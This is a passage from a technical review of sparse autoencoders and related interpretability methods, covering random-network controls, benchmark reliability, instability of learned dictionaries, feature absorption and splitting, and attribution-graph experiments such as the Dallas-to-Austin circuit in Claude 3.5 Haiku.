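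The published examples show the same contrast. Latents in random networks responded to "trainers", "papers" or "Fest", while one in the trained network responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. The language model's descriptions of the latents could hide this contrast. One latent in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

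### Structure that comes from the text

There is a straightforward reason why a random network might have readable latents. Suppose its input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

A random matrix changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. If "trainers" always enters the network as the same vector, the matrix will always turn it into the same new vector, which an SAE can then find.

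A random network with nonlinearities can still preserve sparse structure in its inputs. Heap and colleagues represented three sparse features in two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with ReLUs. The outputs still lay along separate arms, with fewer points between the arms than in the inputs. In other tests, random networks seemed to make even unstructured inputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues didn't determine whether preserving the structure of text or adding apparent structure mattered more in their transformers.

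The comparison with the dead salmon therefore holds only partly. A random transformer's activations contain information about which token it is processing, whereas the salmon's brain presumably held no information about the emotions in the photographs. An SAE with a latent for "trainers" has found something real in those activations, but this doesn't show that the network learned it or that it plays a particular role in producing the output.

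The noise control also rules out the crudest version of the worry, that the method would find readable parts in anything, because it didn't find them when the activations had no consistent relationship to the text. The experiment does show that a high average score can't distinguish learned components from words that the network merely passes along. It doesn't show that an integrated network would score well, because nobody has established that random transformers are integrated in the strong sense. A trained network known to be integrated would be a better control for that, but Heap and colleagues didn't have one.

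### Whether better measures separate trained from random networks

Many researchers blamed the scoring. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that latents for single tokens are the easiest to explain, since "activates on this token" is a complete description. The thread also quotes a 2023 control experiment in which Bricken and colleagues also found many single-token latents in a one-layer transformer with random weights. Other latents in that experiment responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them sensibly.

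Chess is a stronger test because researchers know what a model needs to track. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) fitted SAEs to a transformer trained on lists of chess moves and to a random transformer of the same design, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained model and 0.01 on the random one. The list of moves doesn't include the position of every piece, so a network has to work that out and can't just pass tokens along.

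Even this test needed a control for easy answers. At the first layer, where the model had barely computed the board state, the score was 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

The chess result is good evidence that SAEs can recover structure that a network learned in training, but it may not transfer directly to language. Heap and colleagues note that language has many rare concepts that suit a sparse description, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare.

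### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much the learned directions contribute to an SAE's scores. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values. The second could adjust its random decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third had fixed random encoder weights and learned only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

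The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active latents per token. The probing scores are the accuracy of classifiers that use the single best latent or the best five. The editing test swaps latent values between, say, Paris and Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city, such as which language people speak there.

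| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

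The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The best baseline for editing is clearly worse at probing, and the best one for probing is much worse at editing. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

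The restriction to a cosine of 0.8 also leaves the SAE considerable room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting directions, but a decoder direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly. If u is its starting direction and v is a feature direction perpendicular to u, the SAE may learn 0.8u + 0.6v. This has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This freedom may be why the baseline edits so much better than the one with a fixed decoder. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with the feature, and reduced the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681.

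Some of the similarity may be limited to particular tests. The editing test was not very informative at the other two sites, where trained and restricted SAEs all scored close to 0.5. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because the score averages success in changing the target with success in leaving everything else alone. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) edited only a few latents to try to control which person GPT-2 small named in a sentence. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

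### How coarse the scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited several of these tests. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Two single runs of one-latent probing had to differ by at least 0.035 for him to be confident that the difference was real. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692 in the table is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed in only one setting, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction.

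Probing accuracy can be high even when the learned directions only partly match the true ones. Shi and colleagues report that in the audit, probing accuracy for single features on artificial data stayed above 0.99, while the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs scored lower on two other tests as training continued.

Coarse tests may therefore explain why random baselines do so well. But if a test can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, earlier high scores on it weren't strong evidence of learned directions.

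Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data avoid this problem because the true features are known. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each input, recovered three features but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, far more than the other three types of SAE. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

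The correct decomposition existed in every case, so the failures came from the methods. TopK's success doesn't show which method to trust on language models, because its frozen versions performed about as well as the trained version on real activations.

### Why a wide dictionary can describe almost anything

A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation is the extreme case of a trivial decomposition, but ordinary dictionaries have some of the same freedom to fit activations. If activations are spread evenly in all directions through 2,304 dimensions, with no features, a fixed set of 160 random directions can account for only 160/2,304, or about 7%, of their variance. But an SAE can use a different set for each activation. If it has 73,728 random directions and uses the 160 closest to the activation's direction, the share rises to a little over 40%, by a rough calculation.

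Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance in real activations when its directions were spread evenly in this way. The close match is partly luck, since real activations aren't evenly spread, but a dictionary can explain a good deal of variance without learning any directions. A wider dictionary also does better in probing, because it is more likely to contain a latent that happens to track a given concept.

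Sparsity limits this freedom, but counting active latents understates how complicated the description is, because it must also identify which latents are active. Specifying 160 out of 73,728 takes about 1,640 bits, or roughly 10 bits per latent, before giving any of their values. A wider dictionary can use fewer active latents just because it has more specialized ones to choose from.

Testing a dictionary on new data rules out memorized activations, since a dictionary that stores each training example separately will usually do badly on new ones. Another useful check is how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary gets wider. Shi and colleagues report that, for GPT-2 small, the part of the error that width can reduce is proportional to width to the power −0.26, compared with about −0.04 for random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. Doubling the width therefore removes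 about 16% of this error for GPT-2 small and 3% for the Gaussian data. Real activations contain regularities that a dictionary can use and that Gaussian noise lacks, but some of them may come from the text. Latents for single words in a random transformer would also pass a test on new text, because the same words occur there.

Researchers can address this remaining problem with causal tests, in which they change a latent and check whether the output changes as the latent's description predicts. These tests also need a limit on how many latents an edit can use, because an edit that draws on thousands may succeed by combining directions that mean little individually. Success with a few latents chosen in advance is more informative.

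### Controls for a successful decomposition

Together, these experiments suggest several controls for anyone who claims to have divided a network into meaningful parts:

- Run the whole analysis on a randomized network with weights of the same scale, and report the difference between the scores. Repeating it with the trained embeddings in place tests whether the result was already present in them.
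- Train frozen dictionaries of the same width and sparsity on the trained network. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using all three of their baselines, several random seeds where possible, and a separate comparison for each test.
- Check whether the current token alone predicts a latent's activity. If it does, the latent is poor evidence of anything more complicated.
- Test descriptions on new kinds of text, including cases where the latent should stay inactive.
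- Predict the effects of changing a small number of latents, then compare the results with the same edits using random directions.
- Try the method and its scoring on a system with known features. In Chanin's audit, one popular score ranked a dictionary containing only true features, with exact values, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A score that fails this badly can't show that a decomposition is correct.

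## Where dictionaries disagree and what they leave out

If a trained network has one true set of parts, different searches should produce the same list. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features by training several dictionaries on the same network and comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units can be split into smaller ones.

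A decomposition can be correct even if its latents divide further, just as an engine is a part of a car even though a mechanic can take it apart. It is more worrying if two dictionaries of the same size, fitted to the same activations, contain different latents.

### Two training runs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This standard is fairly generous because it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

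Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were quite clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

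When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Perhaps each SAE is too small to hold all the network's features and picks up a different selection. In the simplest version of this idea, every latent has the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, so only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The unshared latents could correspond to features so rare that each run finds only a few of them, or they could be arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs, but some unshared latents were often active too.

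Some of the disagreement comes from the method. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with wider dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training objective has many local optima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions.

Two SAEs can also find the same subspace but learn different directions within it. If they represent the same plane with different pairs of axes, for example, none of their latents will match. According to Shi and colleagues, some studies find stable subspaces where individual directions are unstable.

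More training runs could help separate these explanations. If the network has a limited number of features, new runs should eventually stop producing new latents, whereas new arbitrary directions would keep appearing. Over nine runs, the share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline best. That favours arbitrary directions, but nine runs are too few to rule out a large set of rare features.

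### Missing latents and divisible latents

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by adding a latent from a large SAE to a small one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the small SAE already represented the latent's information, and the combined dictionary now counts it twice. Because there are too many combinations to test, they used a shortcut for GPT-2 small and treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

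By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary were missing from the smaller one, which had 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

As expected, a dictionary of 768 latents leaves something out. Larger dictionaries contain some latents that each resemble several of the smaller dictionary's latents, so they don't simply add to it. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a latent for "blue square" even if colour and shape vary independently.

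To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents to represent 49,152 directions and used about four for each. It represented the direction for Albert Einstein with latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-latents for one direction, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time.

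The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5%, so the directions do have components in common. But nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, and the Einstein direction may well contain something specific to Einstein. The experiment also examined only the dictionary, so it can't show whether the network itself computes with "Einstein", with "scientist" and "German", or with both.

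If these compound latents are a side effect of the sparsity penalty, they should split into separate latents in dictionaries that have more latents and allow more of them to be active at once. Those separate latents should then stay the same as the dictionaries grow. If they keep splitting in new ways, a final list is less likely to exist.

### The latent that skipped "short"

Researchers call it splitting when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Splitting can occur even when there is no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues (2025), who used artificial data consisting of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

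In a related failure called absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover. Shi and colleagues give an example from a study of spelling in Gemma 2 2B by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues. One latent responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated a separate latent for that word. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent.

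The sparsity penalty explains why training might produce this gap. If one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" both have value 1 on the word "short", the penalty is 2. The SAE can instead switch off the general latent on this word and add its direction to that of the specific one. The reconstruction is still perfect, and if the combined direction has length 1, the penalty falls to about 1.4. Training on artificial data likewise favored a latent for "A with B" over one for B.

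Absorption is hard to notice because the examples that activate a latent may all fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a latent, and checked whether the latent responded. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that really had activated it. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that a latent responds to, fell as dictionaries became wider. Absorption is one possible cause of low sensitivity, but the test doesn't distinguish it from others.

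Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. Training requires the first group of latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. A general latent in the first group still has to fire on "short", because the first group must reconstruct the activation without the specific latent in a later group. Shi and colleagues review a comparison of seven SAE designs in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka.

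But the nested groups introduce another error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. An SAE with too few latents reduces its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features. In their simplest example, an SAE has one latent for two features, and the rarer feature occurs in one fifth of the cases where the more common one does. The latent learns the common feature plus about a quarter as much of the rare one. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are especially prone to this because they are narrow. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found some mixing at every width up to 65,536 latents. Shi and colleagues also report that on the artificial data without any hierarchy, a Matryoshka SAE recovered only 0.03% of the features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them.

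A faulty dictionary better explains the spelling example. A linear probe found a direction for "starts with S", and removing that direction from the "short" latent removed the latent's effect on spelling. The model therefore had a usable direction for the letter even on the word where the general latent did not activate. The same test could settle other cases of absorption. If no single direction worked across the whole category, the gap might come from the network's representation rather than the dictionary.

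### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers usually choose how many latents may be active at once by weighing sparsity against accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that some choices prevent an SAE from learning the correct features. They built artificial activations from 50 correlated features, with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 18, it learned many correctly but mixed others, and with five, every latent was a mixture of features.

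These activations contained no superposition, so the problem arose even where separating the features should have been easy. With only five active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the SAE is allowed too few active latents, the true dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training that started there would move away from it.

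The mixtures follow correlations in the data. If two features rarely occur together, a latent for one can pick up a negative amount of the other, so a latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter". Different training runs could easily produce the same error, so agreement between two dictionaries doesn't prove that either is correct.

In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs did best at probing with about 200 active latents per token. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, and the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small averaged 35 to 44. Such a low count may have produced some of the compound latents they found, though a smaller model may also need fewer active latents. But in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, allowing more active latents reduced agreement between runs.

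There may be no single correct number of active latents. At an average of 750, some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. A method that sets a separate threshold for each latent might work better. If latents stayed mixed at every setting, even with separate thresholds, that would be evidence against the assumption that the activations are sums of a few separate directions.

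### The error that remains

Even large dictionaries fail to reconstruct part of the activation. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this remainder in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which Shi and colleagues summarize. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance in relation to the dictionary's width d was roughly

0.186 + 2.708 d^(−0.317)

This formula gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Extrapolating it suggests that no dictionary of this type would get below 18.6%, however wide it was, though another kind might.

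Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the feature's direction remains in the error. The amount can often be read from the activation, so missing features should make the error partly predictable. Across public dictionaries, the formula's average R² over the coordinates of the error ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, where 1 means perfect prediction. The size of the error was easier to predict, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger and smaller dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same tokens.

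With the number of active latents held fixed, the part of the error that a linear formula could predict shrank as dictionaries widened, but the rest stayed about the same size. The predictable part thus behaves like a set of missing features that wider dictionaries gradually capture. To explain the rest, Engels and colleagues suggest that activations may include a dense component, spread over many dimensions at once, that no short list of directions can describe. The SAE itself may also introduce errors. Shi and colleagues warn that the part a linear formula can't predict need not consist of nonlinear features.

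The remaining error affects the model's predictions. To test whether it is dense, researchers could fit dictionaries with different kinds of units, such as planes instead of single directions, while keeping the descriptions equally short. If the error floor dropped, the old dictionaries were using the wrong units. A dense component would become more plausible if the floor stayed the same for every kind of unit tried.

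### Circles and curves

Some representations have a shape that separate directions describe badly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found days of the week, months and years arranged in circles, each within a plane. Shi and colleagues describe a model that represents the number of characters it has written as a position on a curve.

An SAE can describe a circle exactly with directions along two perpendicular axes, but most points then need two active latents. It can instead approximate each point with one latent, using the nearest of several directions spaced around the circle. For a circle of radius 1, the largest squared error is 0.5 with four evenly spaced directions, 0.15 with eight and 0.02 with 24. The loss can therefore keep falling as the SAE adds latents, even though the network has only one circle.

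*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how an SAE divides a limited number of latents between covering a common curve more finely and learning rare features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real activations may, SAEs stopped adding latents much sooner. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

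Circles are evidence against the assumption that every unit is a single direction, but they are not evidence of integration. The plane that contains the days of the week is still a linear subspace, and it could have its own function, separate from other planes' functions. A researcher who found seven overlapping latents for the days would have split one part into seven pieces. Polysemantic neurons present the opposite problem, because each one mixes several parts in a single unit.

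An experiment could compare the two descriptions by moving an activation gradually around the circle. If the model's answers passed through the days in order, and a later layer used the position to compute the day three days ahead, the plane would be the better unit. If each direction affected the output independently of its neighbours, the circle might only reflect which days tend to appear in similar text.

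### A testable theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proposed that we should expect much of this disagreement if networks do have a true list of features. Like most researchers in this area, they assume that a model represents each input as a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths. They call these directions atoms, and assume that there are M of them and that at most K have a strength above zero on any one input. They also assume that small groups of atoms are different enough to be told apart. They prove that if the inputs include a wide enough variety of combinations of atoms, no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K latents per input, and an exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some input.

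This doesn't prove that atoms exist, but another theorem, which the paper calls the recovery principle, makes the theory testable. Under this principle, a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones, provided it uses the right sparsity. Many latents in small dictionaries should therefore reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different text should share the atoms common in both. When a general latent splits, it should come back once the dictionary is large enough to hold it alongside the specific ones.

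Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to those collections shared at most 15% of theirs, and usually about 1%.

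The general latents also reappeared. The table shows how often the latent that best matched "starts with a" responded to four groups of words in one of the models.

| Dictionary width | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed some of the general direction. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that excessive sparsity causes many such failures.

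These results are the best evidence so far that splitting is partly a temporary effect of small dictionaries. They also fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that the most active latents were the most repeatable, since both suggest a stable core of common latents and a less stable set of rare ones. But the core is small. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is under 3,000 latents, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the comparison gives little evidence about the rest.

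The theory's idea of an atom is also weaker when one feature (the child) occurs only with another (the parent). One can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's, and raise the parent's strength to compensate whenever the child is active, without changing any reconstruction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are then no longer unique, and claim only that the dictionary will identify when each feature is active.

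The results also don't rule out every rival explanation. Common words and topics could produce stable latents even if the network had done little with them, as happened in transformers with random weights. Principal components are a weak comparison because they depend heavily on the collection of text. Randomized versions of the embedding models would have been a better control. Peng and colleagues do address curved representations. They argue that ordinary features that tend to occur together can produce a curve, and they show that small sets of latents reproduce the arrangement of dates and colours. Separate directions can therefore describe those curves, but this doesn't show that the models use the directions separately.

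Embedding models summarize whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual streams of language models as a natural next place to test the theory. The atomic account would be best supported if the stable core kept growing there until it made up most of a wide dictionary, a much larger share than in a randomized network, while the unexplained error fell towards zero. If the core stopped growing and the error levelled off under every reasonable choice of sparsity, the better explanation would be that much of the representation isn't made of separate sparse directions.

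## Tests of whether the recovered features do the computing

Even a complete and stable dictionary would describe only what a layer represents, not the operations that Bechtel and Richardson want investigators to assign to parts. Researchers have therefore changed latents to see what depends on them and tried to model the steps between latents.

### What changing a latent shows

Suppose an output stops when a researcher removes latent a, and also when she removes latent b. The network might be combining them, like a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) from latents that are either 0 or 1. Or a might cause b, and b alone might cause the output. The two experiments show that the output depends on each latent, but not how. To tell which arrangement the network uses, she has to remove a and check whether b disappears too.

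Removing latents tests whether they are necessary for a behaviour, and keeping them while removing everything else tests whether they are sufficient. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs both tests on pieces of weight matrices, and the same tests work for latents. The researchers remove a unit by fixing it at its average value, and score a task by the model's margin in favour of right answers over wrong ones. If the full model's margin is 4, the chosen units alone preserve 3.6, and removing them leaves 1, their sufficiency is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the drop from removing them is 3. Both tests are needed because a latent that has a backup can be sufficient without being necessary.

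Forcing a latent to a high value gives weaker evidence. It shows that later layers respond to the direction, but the network might never produce such a value itself. None of these experiments shows how earlier layers computed the latent.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few active latents. Each latent therefore stands for a small rule: when the input contains this direction, add that direction to the output.

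Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where aₖ lists the latent values at layer k and Wₖ₃ contains the directions they add at layer 3. Training minimizes the squared error at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Swapping the latents in for the MLP neurons gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer transformer, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

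To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the replacement model's errors back in and hold its attention patterns and normalization at the values they had in the original model. The outputs then match exactly, but the method guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. The method also makes the direct interactions between latents linear. A latent with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes exactly 1 to the next latent's input, and the contributions from different latents add up.

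An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph shows the errors' effects but not their causes. It also traces the information that attention moves between tokens, but does not explain why attention moved it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and causes a 20% reduction in the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group related latents by hand.

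### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin".

The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. One was a memorized direct link. In the other, the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and the word "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital latents together promoted "Austin".

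Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group of latents in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group but left the Texas group largely unaffected. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model produced words that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

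The researchers could disrupt finding the state and asking for a capital independently, which is good evidence that they are separate operations. The swap is especially convincing because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the right capital of a different state. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the circuit is partly specialized for states.

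Some agreement between graphs and experiments is less informative. The intervention technique holds latents at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Failure to explain the other prompts doesn't show that the model has no separable parts there, since the transcoder may lack the necessary latents or the explanation may lie in the attention patterns. But we also can't assume that a better tool would find similar circuits for those prompts.

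A cross-layer transcoder can also get the number of steps wrong. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A single latent that responds to "Dallas" could produce both results, replacing two latents with one and hiding the second step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. Some of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin might therefore come from the transcoder. This bias gives less reason to doubt the longer route, because it favours short routes and the swap was an experiment on the original model.

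### Storing features and computing with them

The toy models of 2022 mostly stored and reproduced features, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the computation involved was largely trivial. A working layer also has to compute new features, such as "Texas and capital", from old ones. Overlapping directions make this harder because interference in the inputs can produce false results.

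*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute every pairwise "and" of its features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it activates only when at least two of them are present. To read "a and b", the decoder averages the neurons that receive both. Other pairs can activate some of the same neurons, but this is rare if few features are active.

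Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how far such sharing can go. One of their tasks is to rearrange a list of features in any specified order, using a fixed architecture whose parameters alone determine the order. Three features have 3! = 6 possible orders. Two bits of parameters have only four settings, so the network needs at least three bits. For m′ features the number of bits must be at least log₂(m′!), which grows like m′ log m′. The same limit applies to computing m′ pairwise "ands", and a version of it holds even if the network makes some mistakes. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits and the layers are square, with n² weights for n neurons, then

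n = Ω(√(m′ log m′))

where Ω means "at least proportional to". Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, with O(√m′ log m′) neurons. Merely representing m′ sparse features can take as few as O(log m′). For a million features, ignoring constants, that is about 20 neurons to represent them and about 4,500 to compute them.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family. A task with a regular pattern, such as leaving every feature in its original place, might need much less. Still, the gap means that the number of features in a dictionary is a poor guide to how many operations a layer performs, since many of those features may only pass through it.

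Reading a computed feature doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report that, in Hänni and colleagues' analysis, someone who knows the weights of a suitable random one-layer network can read all pairwise "ands" from it. A probe that finds "a and b" may therefore have found a by-product that no later layer uses.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Theory can show that weights for computing in superposition exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to have a case where it did. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this strategy would give, apparently because it was computing more than 50 of the 100 functions.

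Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network carried its inputs in slightly overlapping directions and passed them straight through to the output as well as through the neurons. This accidentally changed the task from y = ReLU(x) to

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs together. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that had already learned the mixed task also fell back to the loss of the obvious strategy when they continued its training on the clean one. The better loss had therefore come from fitting the mixture.

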